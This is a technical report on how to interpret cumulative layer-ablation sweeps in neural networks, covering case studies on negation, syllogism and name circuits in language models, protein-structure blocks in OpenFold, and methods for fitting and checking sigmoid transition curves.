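The logit lens gave smaller gains, especially in Llama-3.1, where its best result was 14 points below the attention sink's. The main difference is that the sink leaves the later MLPs running, while the logit lens skips them. Zhou and colleagues also found MLPs in about layers 17 to 25 of Llama-3.1 that seem to turn an internal representation such as "not in Asia" into the names of places outside Asia. Skipping those layers would remove this step along with the harmful attention.

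Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to "shortcut" attention heads, which promote words that often occur near the concept in the question regardless of the "not". The cumulative curve alone doesn't show which of the removed layers contain these heads, so the researchers sank the attention in a sliding window of layers in Llama-3.1. For this test they used several acceptable answers per prompt, applied the sink only at the final position, and kept the attention patterns in all other layers at their intact values. A window around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, one around layer 17 improved it, and windows much later had little effect. The heads that gather the negation and the ones that work against it are therefore only a few layers apart, and most of the layers that the cumulative cut removes are irrelevant to the result.

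Both tests sink every head in a layer, so they can locate the shortcut in certain layers but can't identify individual heads. The claim that the shortcut comes from pre-training rests on checkpoints of OLMo-2. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then rose and stabilised. A model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the fall suggests the model had learned a systematic preference for the wrong answer.

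This case also shows how rescaling a curve could fail. The intact accuracy is close to 50%, and a model that receives no information from the prompt may also score about 50%. The denominator of R could then be close to zero or negative, which would make R meaningless, though the raw accuracy curve would still be readable.

### Removing and restoring a known circuit

A researcher with a candidate circuit can ablate only its heads. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) did this for syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 384 heads. A typical prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the metric is the logit of C minus the logit of B. GPT-2 Medium prefers C to B in 67% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two.

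The circuit works by correcting an error. Some heads repeat the first premise, which favours the wrong answer, B. Induction heads in layers 6 to 8 combine information about the two mentions of B, and a head in layer 12 then uses it to suppress B. Nine mover heads between layers 10 and 24 carry the results to the last position. Four of them favour the correct answer, C, and five favour B.

Kim and colleagues ran two cumulative series on 90 prompts, replacing the outputs of ablated heads with their means:

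- In the removal series, all heads start out intact. The experimenters ablate the circuit's heads one after another, from the latest layers to the earliest, and leave all other heads alone. This tests whether the circuit is necessary.
- In the restoration series, all heads start out ablated. The experimenters restore the circuit's heads from the earliest layers to the latest, while all heads outside the circuit stay ablated. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient.

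The logit difference declined consistently as Kim and colleagues removed the circuit's heads, and it returned to the intact model's level once they had restored the whole circuit. Replacing the letters with numbers, or "All A are B" with "Each A is B", did not change either result. They conclude that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for symbolic syllogisms. They ran the same tests on the other 14 unconditionally valid forms of syllogism. The circuit passed both tests in every form on which the model reached at least 60% accuracy, but in only one of the forms on which the model's accuracy was lower.

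Both series cut the circuit in the same direction, so halfway through either one, the circuit's early heads are active and its late heads are missing. The series differ only in the heads outside the circuit, which are intact in the first and ablated in the second. Neither series runs the late circuit heads without the early ones, so the curves can't show whether the late heads depend on the early ones. The evidence that they do comes from another experiment, in which Kim and colleagues changed the signal along individual paths between heads and found that the suppression head in layer 12 relies on four induction heads in layers 6 to 8.

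When real words replaced the letters, removing the circuit always lowered the score. Restoring it recovered much of the score when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans". When they were false, as in "All people are blond", the score rose as heads were restored but never reached the intact model's score. Kim and colleagues suggest that heads outside the circuit encode beliefs about the world and interfere with the reasoning.

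The failed recovery fits this explanation only loosely. If the other heads mainly pushed against the correct answer, the circuit should have scored higher without them. It scored lower, so either those heads helped on balance or replacing them with their means disrupted the circuit. Swapping the subject of the syllogism, which should not affect the answer, gives better evidence that world knowledge interferes. With real words, the swap lowered the logit difference by 0.66 on average, about three times the baseline value, while with letters it had no effect on average. The effect varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

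The cumulative series covers only GPT-2 Medium, but Kim and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in newer models by copying activations between runs. They found a compatible pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In two Qwen 2.5 models, the suppression takes place at the last token position instead.

### Cutting from both ends

The most complete pair of sweeps comes from *Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026), which studied OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold2. Its main part, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks, which correspond to the layers of a language model. The blocks maintain two sets of vectors, one representing an alignment of related protein sequences (the multiple sequence alignment, or MSA) and the other representing each pair of residues, the units of the protein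 chain.

Khire and colleagues ablated one type of component at a time:

- the Pair Transition, an MLP that updates the pair vectors;
- the MSA Transition, an MLP that updates the alignment vectors;
- the triangle mechanisms, which update the vector of each pair by using a third residue.

They skipped the component's update, which amounts to zero ablation, and left everything else running. In the forward series, they skipped it from the first block up to a boundary (an up-to-layer sweep in this report's terms), and in the reverse series, from a boundary to the last block (a from-layer sweep). They measured the TM-score, which compares the predicted structure with the experimentally determined one. A score above 0.5 generally means that the two structures have the same overall fold. They tested 552 proteins on which the intact model scored above 0.7. With three types of component, two directions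 and 48 boundaries, this required about 159,000 predictions, so they ran each one only once.

In the forward series, skipping the Pair Transition lowered the TM-score by around 0.7, nearly the whole score, as the boundary moved from block 10 to block 20 (numbered from 0, as in the paper). Skipping the triangle mechanisms caused a sudden drop at around block 30. In the reverse series, the score fell sharply when ablation of the MSA Transition reached the middle blocks. Even within the forward series, the curves for two types of component fall at clearly different depths, so the Evoformer has no single depth at which structure prediction appears.

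The plots show each protein's curve in grey behind the mean in black. This is good practice, since a gradual mean can come from individual curves that drop abruptly at different depths.

Khire and colleagues interpret the curves alongside probes that decode the distances between residues at each block. The decoded distances became more accurate up to about block 18, changed little until about block 33, and then improved again. Impossible triangles, in which one side is longer than the other two combined, became rarer over two separate ranges of blocks. The first range overlaps with the drop for the Pair Transition, and the second is near the drop for the triangle mechanisms. The plateau in distance accuracy coincides with the drop for the MSA Transition. Based on these results, they propose a repeated "match and correct" pattern, in which the model uses the related sequences and then corrects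 the geometry.

This remains a hypothesis. A steep drop between blocks 10 and 20 in the forward series means the model can do without the Pair Transition in its first 10 blocks but not in its first 20. Blocks 10 to 20 may matter more than the earlier ones, or the damage may accumulate until the remaining network can no longer compensate for it. Khire and colleagues note that each point reflects the cumulative intervention, not the effect of one block. They also report that randomly rearranged probe errors produce a similar trend in impossible triangles across depth, so it is unclear whether the model is correcting geometry.

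*All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, cuts from the input end. It makes a token "wait" for a chosen number of layers before the token can receive information specific to the prompt. After the wait, the experiment replaces the token's residual stream with its average over many inputs that have the same token at the same position. The average retains what the token is and the general effect of having a context, but no information about the other tokens in this prompt.

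This avoids much of the off-distribution damage that makes up-to-layer sweeps hard to interpret, because the later layers receive a nearly normal early representation of the token. Early layers can also still do work common to all arithmetic prompts, such as recognising a number's value. The paper concludes that the models solve mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from the other tokens. This agrees with the result for addition in Llama-3, where the last position needed no further information from the rest of the prompt after layer 16.

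### What each cut leaves intact

In this table, the ablated side means the layers to which the cut applies.

| Study | What the cut removes | Direction | What still works on the ablated side | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sia and colleagues | Attention to instructions and examples | From-layer | All heads, on the remaining tokens; all MLPs | Plateau from about layer 13 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 25 in GPT-Neo |
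| *Internal Chain-of-Thought* | Attention to examples | From-layer | All heads, on the remaining tokens; all MLPs | Different layers for different subtasks |
| *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* | The output of all heads | From-layer | All MLPs | Collapse if the cut starts at layer 16 or earlier |
| Zhou and colleagues, attention sink | Attention to all but the first and current tokens | From-layer | All heads, on those two tokens; all MLPs | Accuracy on negation rises by 7.8 to 20.7 points |
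| Zhou and colleagues, logit lens | All heads and MLPs | From-layer | Only the final normalisation and unembedding | Accuracy on negation rises by 1.8 to 16.4 points |
| Kim and colleagues, removal | Circuit heads, latest first | From-layer, within the circuit | All heads outside the circuit; all MLPs | Score declines as circuit heads disappear |
| Kim and colleagues, restoration | All heads outside the circuit, and circuit heads not yet restored | From-layer, within the circuit | All MLPs | Score returns fully for symbolic syllogisms |
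| Khire and colleagues, forward | One type of component | Up-to-layer | All other components | Drops at blocks 10 to 20 (Pair Transition) and around 30 (triangle mechanisms) |
| Khire and colleagues, reverse | One type of component | From-layer | All other components | Drop in the middle blocks (MSA Transition) |
| *All for One* | Information about the other tokens in the prompt | Up-to-layer | The token's identity and the average effect of context | Arithmetic takes place at the last token |

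## Fitting a sigmoid to the curve, and what the fit can mean

Many from-layer curves start flat, climb and level off, roughly like a sigmoid. Fitting a sigmoid reduces up to 80 scores to two numbers, a depth and a width, that are easy to compare between models. There appears to be no standard published method for fitting a sigmoid to a head-ablation curve, so this section applies ordinary curve fitting to R(ℓ). The nearest published example, *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026), fits the same formula to the accuracy of probes at each layer, without ablating anything.

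### The four-parameter logistic

The usual formula is the four-parameter logistic:

R(ℓ) = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − ℓ0)/s))

- a is the height of the plateau on the left and b the height of the plateau on the right. In a from-layer sweep they should be near 0 and 1, and in an up-to-layer sweep near 1 and 0.
- ℓ0 is the midpoint. At ℓ = ℓ0 the exponential equals 1, so R is halfway between a and b.
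- s is a positive number of layers that sets how gradual the transition is. The slope is steepest at the midpoint, where R changes by (b − a)/(4s) per layer.

The width follows from solving the formula for depth. Let p be the fraction of the way from a to b. Then

ℓ = ℓ0 + s · ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, about 2.2, and for p = 0.1 it is −ln 9. The distance between the two depths is 2 · ln 9 · s, or about 4.4s. A fit with s = 1.5 therefore takes about 6.6 layers to rise from 10% to 90%. Some papers, including Rahbar's, use a steepness β = 1/s, which makes the distance about 4.4/β.

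Midpoints usually fall between two layers, and whether to round them up or down depends on the direction of the sweep. In the earlier example with an induction head in layer 8, the from-layer curve jumps between cutoffs 8 and 9, so its midpoint is 8.5. Those two runs differ only in whether layer 8 is ablated, so the midpoint rounds down to 8. The up-to-layer curve drops between cutoffs 2 and 3 because of the previous-token head in layer 3, so its midpoint of 2.5 rounds up to 3.

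The "task recognition point" from the context-masking experiments marks the start of the upper plateau, so a midpoint isn't comparable with it either. If the plateau starts at 90% of the rise, the task recognition point comes 2.2s layers after the midpoint.

### Fitting with 12 to 80 depths

Least squares is good enough for the fit. Rahbar starts the search with ℓ0 at the layer where the curve crosses half its range and takes the initial steepness from the slope there. The main difficulty is that a 12-layer model gives only 12 points for four parameters, and perhaps three of those points lie on the rise. If one plateau is barely visible, different combinations of its height and the midpoint can fit about equally well. Fixing that plateau at 0 or 1 is then reasonable, as long as it is reported.

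Very sharp transitions cause a different problem, because the fit can't determine the exact midpoint or s. In the Llama-3 addition experiment, the whole transition fell between cutoffs 16 and 17. Any midpoint well inside that gap fits almost perfectly if s is small enough, and reducing s further makes no difference. The fit therefore shows only that the transition lies between those cutoffs and is less than one layer wide.

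Rahbar's results show what happens without such a limit. Of 504 fits across 12 models, 116 reached the maximum steepness the fitting code allowed, β = 300. The average β over 11 models on clean inputs was 113, which is a width of 0.04 layers by the paper's formula. The plots show depth as a fraction of the model, and if the fits did too, 0.04 would be about one layer of a 24-layer model. Either way, the transition is too narrow for measurements one layer apart to resolve.

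A steep fit may not mean there is a transition. Rahbar ran the fits with shuffled labels, where a probe has nothing to learn and the curve should be flat. Six models gave a steepness of exactly 0, but the average over all 11 was 11.8, or a width of 0.37 layers. The fits that hit the maximum steepness came mostly from heavily corrupted inputs, on which the probes were close to chance. A sigmoid can fit a small random jump in a flat curve by making the jump very steep, so fitting one makes sense only when the difference between the plateaus is much larger than the noise.

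The estimates were also unstable. The main results give Pythia-1.4B a steepness of 176. A separate analysis of its training checkpoints, with 200 sentences per task, reports values near zero from step 4,000 to the end of training, even though the last checkpoint should be the same model.

Intervals would expose much of this, and a bootstrap over prompts provides them:

1. Draw as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement.
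2. Recompute S_intact, S_all and every S(ℓ) from this sample, and convert them into a new R curve.
3. Fit the sigmoid and record the midpoint and width.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each value.

The resampling has to be over prompts because the depths are not independent observations. Every cutoff uses the same prompts, so one odd prompt can shift the whole curve. If several prompts are variants of one question, as in the negation experiments, they should be resampled together. Intervals on the individual scores don't replace this resampling, because they show the uncertainty of each score but not that of a fitted midpoint. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), for example, draws intervals of this kind around a cumulative head-ablation curve, using the Wilson 95% interval, a standard interval for proportions.

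Even a good bootstrap interval only covers the choice of prompts, not the shift that a different replacement value might cause.

### Comparing the sigmoid with other shapes

A sigmoid will fit almost any curve that goes up, so it needs competitors. A straight line has two parameters, a single step has three (two levels and a position), the logistic has four and two steps have five. A common way to compare them is AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises parameters:

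AICc = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

n is the number of depths, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of parameters plus one for the noise. A lower score is better. The penalty for extra parameters is severe for shallow models. With 12 depths, a two-step fit scores better than the sigmoid only if it cuts the squared error by more than half, while with 80 depths a 3% cut is enough. A 12-layer sweep therefore gives little evidence about whether a transition has one stage or two.

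Rahbar used AICc to compare a line, a sigmoid and a step. The paper's rule, which is sensible to copy, is to treat a curve as compatible with both a gradual transition and a true step unless the step's AICc is better by at least 4.

AICc assumes independent errors, which a layer sweep violates. It also doesn't suit an unconstrained monotone curve (the closest fit that never falls), because the number of levels in that curve depends on the data. Testing on held-out prompts avoids both problems. Each shape is fitted to the average curve from half of the prompts, then scored on how well it predicts the average curve from the other half. If the monotone curve predicts clearly better than the sigmoid, the data contain structure that the sigmoid misses. If the plain average of the first half predicts better than the monotone curve, the curve probably has real dips.

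*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a similar check on a geometric measure of each layer's activations. Simple one-peaked curves fitted well, with an R² (the share of variation the fit accounts for) of at least 0.9 for most models. More flexible curves fitted no better, which the paper takes as evidence against additional structure. But the measured profiles rise, level off and fall again, so the high R² is for a shape that a sigmoid cannot produce.

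### Ten abrupt prompts make one smooth curve

Suppose a 24-layer model handles ten prompts, and that each prompt's R jumps from 0 to 1 at a single cutoff. The jumps come at layers 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15 and 16. The average at each cutoff is the fraction of prompts that have already jumped:

| Cutoff | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean R | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

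With the plateaus fixed at 0 and 1, the best logistic has a midpoint of 12.5 and s of about 1.07, which gives a width of 4.7 layers. It never misses the average by more than 0.04. The competitors do worse over the 24 cutoffs:

| Shape | R² |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.86 |
| One step | 0.93 |
| Two steps | 0.98 |
| Logistic | 0.999 |

The comparison correctly picks the logistic as the best description of the average. Yet no prompt has a gradual transition, and the width of 4.7 layers measures how much the prompts differ from each other. (A straight line still reaches 0.86, so a high R² by itself is not much of an achievement.)

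Such differences between inputs are realistic. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) defines an example's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which all probes agree with the network's final classification. Easy examples settled after a few layers, while difficult ones took more.

The same averaging effect appears in theories of how accuracy grows with model size. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) gives a mathematical model in which accuracy on a uniform task jumps at one size, but accuracy on a mixture of subtasks rises in a single smooth curve if their difficulty varies enough around one peak. This suggests that if a layer sweep averaged two groups of prompts, one switching at layer 8 and the other at layer 20, the averaged curve would have a plateau that exists in neither group.

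Control curves have the same problem. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads cumulatively in order of a score and compared the result with the mean of repeated runs that removed heads in random order. This mean can decline smoothly even if each random run drops abruptly, because the drops can come at different points. A steeper curve for the ranked heads is therefore weak evidence unless the individual random runs are also shown.

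The remedy is to plot one curve per prompt, as the OpenFold study did for its proteins, and to report the spread of the midpoints alongside the width of the mean curve. If single prompts are too noisy, one can first average over several paraphrases of the same question.

### Steady growth can look like a threshold

Saturation can produce a sigmoid even with a single prompt. Let the logit difference between the right and wrong answers at cutoff ℓ be

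D(ℓ) = ℓ − 12

Restoring any one layer adds exactly 1, so no layer is special. If the metric is the probability of the right answer when only these two answers count, it is

P(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D(ℓ))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − 12)))

This is the logistic with a = 0, b = 1, ℓ0 = 12 and s = 1. The probability is 5% at cutoff 9, 27% at cutoff 11, 73% at cutoff 13 and 95% at cutoff 15. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the function forms between layers 9 and 15. If the metric is the logit difference instead, R rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across the whole model.

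The fitted width s reflects how fast the logit difference grows. If each layer added g to the difference instead of 1, s would be 1/g. The midpoint is the cutoff where the right answer's logit overtakes the wrong answer's, so it depends on which wrong answer is chosen. Choosing one whose logit is 6 lower at every cutoff moves the midpoint from 12 to 6 with no change to the model.

The distortion is large at realistic values. GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on the name task is 3.56, which corresponds to a two-choice probability of 97%. Halving the difference lowers the probability to 86%. If full ablation brings the logit difference to zero, R at this halfway point is 0.5 when computed from logits and 0.75 from probabilities.

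Accuracy is worse, because for one prompt it can only be 0 or 1. Even if a prompt's logit difference grows steadily, its accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 when the difference passes zero, and averaging these jumps over prompts produces a sigmoid again. Distinguishing gradual from abrupt change therefore requires both per-prompt curves and an unsaturated metric. The metric alone is not enough, because the ten abrupt prompts would average to the same smooth curve if R came from logit differences.

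The logit difference is the natural choice of metric, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) includes a continuous metric in its definition of a task. The logit difference is still an imperfect measure, because the final normalisation rescales the whole residual stream and the layers' contributions therefore don't strictly add up.

Even if single prompts still show a sigmoid in their logit differences after both remedies, that doesn't imply a threshold or a self-reinforcing process. If many heads each add the same small amount, and most of them sit in the middle layers, their running total is S-shaped because of where they are. Li and Subramani plot the cumulative share of circuit components by layer, a curve that has to climb from 0 to 1 whatever the components do. An easy check is to plot the same count for the suspected circuit next to R(ℓ). If the two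 curves have the same shape, the sigmoid gives no information beyond the heads' positions.

### Shapes that a sigmoid misdescribes

A sigmoid has one rise, symmetric around its midpoint, between two flat ends. Several plausible curves break this pattern:

- *A plateau in the middle.* If R rises to 0.5 at layer 8, stays there, and rises to 1 at layer 20, a sigmoid puts the midpoint near layer 14, where nothing happens. Two midpoints describe this curve, and one does not.
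- *A dip.* If R falls over a few layers before rising again, the fit treats the dip as noise. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, measures the size of such violations as well as detecting them. For a layer sweep, the equivalent is the largest drop between an earlier cutoff and a later one, with a bootstrap interval.
- *Overshoot.* In the negation experiments, accuracy peaked at a middle cutoff and then fell to the intact model's level. A sigmoid fitted to such a curve will tend to put its upper plateau somewhere between the peak and the end, at a height where the curve never settles.
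- *A peak in a single layer.* This is common when an experiment intervenes at one layer at a time. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), the normalised effect of an intervention on one head of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.540 at layer 15, 1.848 at layer 16 and −0.049 at layer 17. A sigmoid should not be fitted to data of this kind at all.

Clipping R to the range from 0 to 1 hides overshoot. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the main result, from an intervention on several heads at layer 16, was 1.870 before clipping and 0.969 after. The clipped value looks like almost perfect recovery, but the raw value is nearly twice what perfect recovery would give. Curves should therefore be fitted and plotted using unclipped values.

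Effects can also come from layers that aren't next to each other. *Deneb-Vritra* blocked the attention from a marker to a name in one layer at a time and measured how often the model still took a shortcut based on the name. The rate fell by at least five percentage points when the blocked layer was 13, 16, 17 or 20, and it fell most, by 41.2 points, for layer 16. A cumulative curve over these layers could easily have one large step with smaller steps around it. The fitted midpoint would be near layer 16, but you could learn little about the other layers from the fitted width.

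### The half-maximum rule and other summaries

You can read a transition depth from a curve without assuming the curve's shape. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) did this in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* to estimate how many layers a model uses for substantial computation before the remaining layers merely refine the result. They applied the logit lens at each layer of Qwen2.5 models and compared its prediction with the model's final one using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They defined effective depth as the layer at which this divergence falls below half its maximum.

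The half-maximum rule agrees with a sigmoid's midpoint only if the curve runs between zero and a flat maximum. Suppose R instead rises from a plateau at 0.2 to a plateau at 1, with s = 2. Half the maximum is 0.5, which the curve reaches about one layer before it reaches its midpoint of 0.6. Using the halfway point between the two plateaus avoids this discrepancy.

Hu and colleagues tried two other rules. One picks the layer at which the five most probable tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. The other picks the layer at which the output of a typical attention or MLP block switches from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on HellaSwag, a language-understanding benchmark, the half-maximum rule gave layer 60, the overlap rule 61 and the reinforcement rule 43 (counting from 0). The rules measure different things, so they needn't agree,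 but this means that whether the model is said to "use" 43 layers or 60 depends mostly on the rule.

The half-maximum rule also failed once. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, it gave layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on competition mathematics, but layer 1 on grade-school maths problems, where the overlap rule gave layer 23. A single very large value at the first layer could cause this by raising the maximum so much that every later value falls below half of it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, particularly the two based on the logit lens.

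The main conclusion, that models of different sizes use a similar fraction of their depth, also depends on the rule. On HellaSwag, the fraction rose from 0.61 in the instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.69 in the one with 32 billion under the reinforcement rule, and from 0.79 to 0.95 under the half-maximum rule.

Similar rules exist for other fields and measures. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three connected straight lines to training curves and takes the first bend, which marks the start of a rise instead of its middle. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle layer at which interventions aimed at the input and at the output have the most similar effects. A second criterion gave change points that agreed across tasks to within 2.5% of the model's depth,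 and any threshold rule needs this kind of check. A threshold can also hide the shape of the curve, because an onset depth alone doesn't distinguish a plateau from a hump. In *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026), a measure of how narrowly models focus on their inputs crosses a threshold early and levels off in transformers, but forms a late hump in Mamba models, which don't use attention.

The area under the curve does not depend on a threshold. *AL2* (2020) zeroed from 0% to 100% of the activations in one layer of a classifier and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. For a from-layer sweep, the useful version is the sum of 1 − R(ℓ) over all cutoffs. For a prompt that jumps at layer k, this sum is k − 1. For the ten abrupt prompts it is 12, and adding 1 gives 13, which is exactly the average of their jump layers.

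The area under an average curve is the average of the individual areas, so the depth it gives is also the average of the individual depths. This isn't true of a fitted width. The area doesn't show how gradual a transition is, and an overshoot can cancel a shortfall elsewhere, but it is useful alongside the midpoint. If the two depths differ by more than a layer or so, the curve is probably not a sigmoid.

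## What the curve says about the order of components

A layer-cutoff experiment only tests a model that has lost everything after some depth or everything before it, which limits what the curves can show about order. R(ℓ) is the retained function in the from-layer sweep, and U(ℓ) is its counterpart in the up-to-layer sweep. R(ℓ+1) is then the score with only layers 1 to ℓ working, and U(ℓ) is the score with only the layers after ℓ working.

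### A chain shows only its two ends

Suppose a behaviour needs three stages, in layers a, b and c. Each stage uses the output of the one before, and nothing else in the model can replace any of them, so the behaviour fails if any one of them is removed.

- In the from-layer sweep, all three stages survive only if ℓ is greater than c, so R is 0 up to cutoff c and 1 from cutoff c+1, wherever a and b lie.
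- In the up-to-layer sweep, they survive only if ℓ is less than a, so U is 1 before cutoff a and 0 from there on, wherever b and c lie.

The middle stage affects neither curve. If a is 3 and c is 9, the curves would look the same with the middle stage in any layer from 4 to 8, with no middle stage, or with five middle stages. Together, the sweeps show that no component before layer a or after layer c is indispensable, but they don't show the order of the components between those layers. An experiment that removes only the late components, like both series on the syllogism circuit, finds only one end of that range.

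The curves don't show that the stage in layer c uses the output of the stage in layer a. Suppose the wrong answer starts 1.5 logits ahead, and a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9 each add 1 logit to the right answer. The layer 9 head doesn't use the layer 3 head's output. If the metric is accuracy, the model needs both heads to get the answer right, so R jumps after layer 9 and U drops at layer 3, just as they would if the second head depended on the first. If the metric is the logit difference, each curve has two equal steps, so the independent heads can be distinguished from a chain.

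### What one step of the curve measures

When heads write to the output in parallel without reading each other, the curves are much more informative. If layer i supplies a share w(i) of the score and the shares add up to 1, then

R(ℓ) = w(1) + … + w(ℓ−1)

and therefore R(ℓ+1) − R(ℓ) = w(ℓ). Each step of the curve is one layer's contribution. The up-to-layer sweep gives the same number, as U(ℓ−1) − U(ℓ).

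In general, R(ℓ+1) − R(ℓ) is what layer ℓ contributes when all earlier layers are intact and all later ones are absent, whereas its contribution in the whole model is the loss from removing layer ℓ alone. R(ℓ+1) − R(ℓ) leaves out whatever later layers would have done with layer ℓ's output, including amplifying it. This table compares the two contributions for a model with one relevant component in layer 3 and one in layer 9. The last column gives R(ℓ+1) + U(ℓ) for a split between those two layers.

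| Arrangement | Step in R at layer 3 | Step in R at layer 9 | Loss from removing layer 3 alone | Loss from removing layer 9 alone | R(ℓ+1) + U(ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal parallel contributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two copies, either of which is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The steps of R always add up to 1, but they don't reliably measure each layer's share of the credit. In a chain, the entire change in R occurs at the last stage, while with two copies it occurs at the first.

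The sum in the last column is a useful check that needs no extra runs. A sum well below 1 suggests that the two parts of the model depend on each other. A sum above 1 suggests that they can do the same job, or that one of them contains components that work against the answer. The sum has to be computed for single prompts as well, because values below 1 on some prompts and above 1 on others could average out to 1. General damage to the model also lowers the sum, so the neutral task should get the same check.

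A head's apparent contribution can depend heavily on which other heads are altered with it. For the name task in GPT-2 small, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on another prompt. A replacement succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. No single head had a success rate above 0.073 and no pair exceeded 0.466, but three heads were enough to reach 0.9. Each of those three therefore added at least 0.43 to the success rate when it joined the other two, but at most 0.073 alone. In a sweep with a pass-or-fail metric, the measured effect of such a head would vary widely depending on what the cutoff had already removed.

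### Redundancy shifts and flattens the steps

Suppose layers 8 and 14 each contain a complete copy of a mechanism. R rises after layer 8, because the first copy is enough, and U falls only at layer 14, when the ablation reaches the second. In a chain, the drop in the up-to-layer curve U can't come deeper than the rise in the from-layer curve R. Here it comes six layers deeper, which is a clear sign of redundancy. Someone who ran only the from-layer sweep would place the function in layer 8 and miss layer 14.

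Partial copies also flatten the curves. Suppose heads in layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 can each supply 40% of the function, with the total capped at 100%. R then rises to 0.4 after layer 8, 0.8 after layer 10 and 1 after layer 12, so the head in layer 14 appears to do nothing. In the up-to-layer sweep, the head in layer 8 appears to do nothing, and U falls at layers 10, 12 and 14.

The direction of the sweep also determines whether a backup head can help, because a head can only compensate for the loss of a head in an earlier layer. The backup can therefore delay the drop in the up-to-layer sweep, which removes the earlier head first, but not in the from-layer sweep, which removes the backup first.

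Some apparent backups may have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component, and that the ablation only releases this opposition. They varied the strength λ of an earlier signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much a later component r contributed to the right answer. Within this range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

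E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what r contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly r responds to the signal. If γ is negative, r is called a counterweight. With made-up values of 0.2 for "own" and −0.5 for γ, r contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 once the signal is gone. This head would lower R when the from-layer sweep restores it, because the earlier signal is present, but could help keep U high in the up-to-layer sweep.

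Of 81 later components in four instruction-tuned models, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that visibly promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

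### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that chooses the correct name contains chains, parallel heads, backups and heads that suppress the answer, so it is a good test of what the two sweeps could recover. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model must detect that "John" occurs twice and output the other name. Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes. They count layers from 0, so the head they call 9.9 is in layer 10 of the table.

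| Class | Heads | Layers, counted from 1 | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1, 4 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 3, 5 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6, 7 | At the second "John", use that record to signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 8, 9 | At the final "to", pass on the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
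| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10, 11 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 11, 12 | At the final "to", write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 10, 11, 12 | Take over much of the name movers' role when those are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked out this order by starting at the logits and searching for the heads that feed each group they had already found. Their evidence is particularly strong for the link between the early heads and the S-inhibition heads. When they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with ones carrying the wrong information about the position of the first "John", the score fell by at least 88% of the drop they saw when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads directly.

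The next table gives predictions for both sweeps, derived from the published circuit rather than measured. They assume that the experimenter ablates every head in each layer at every position and leaves the MLPs running. The replacement values are averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve where a name belongs but not which name it is. With all heads ablated, nothing in the model distinguishes the two names at the final position, so S_all should be close to 0.

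| ℓ | Circuit heads in layer ℓ | Share of circuit heads before layer ℓ | R(ℓ), from-layer | U(ℓ), up-to-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0 by definition | Large drop, to about 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8% | About 0 | No further loss |
| 3 | 1 | 8% | About 0 | Somewhat lower |
| 4 | 1 | 12% | About 0 | About 0.2 or less |
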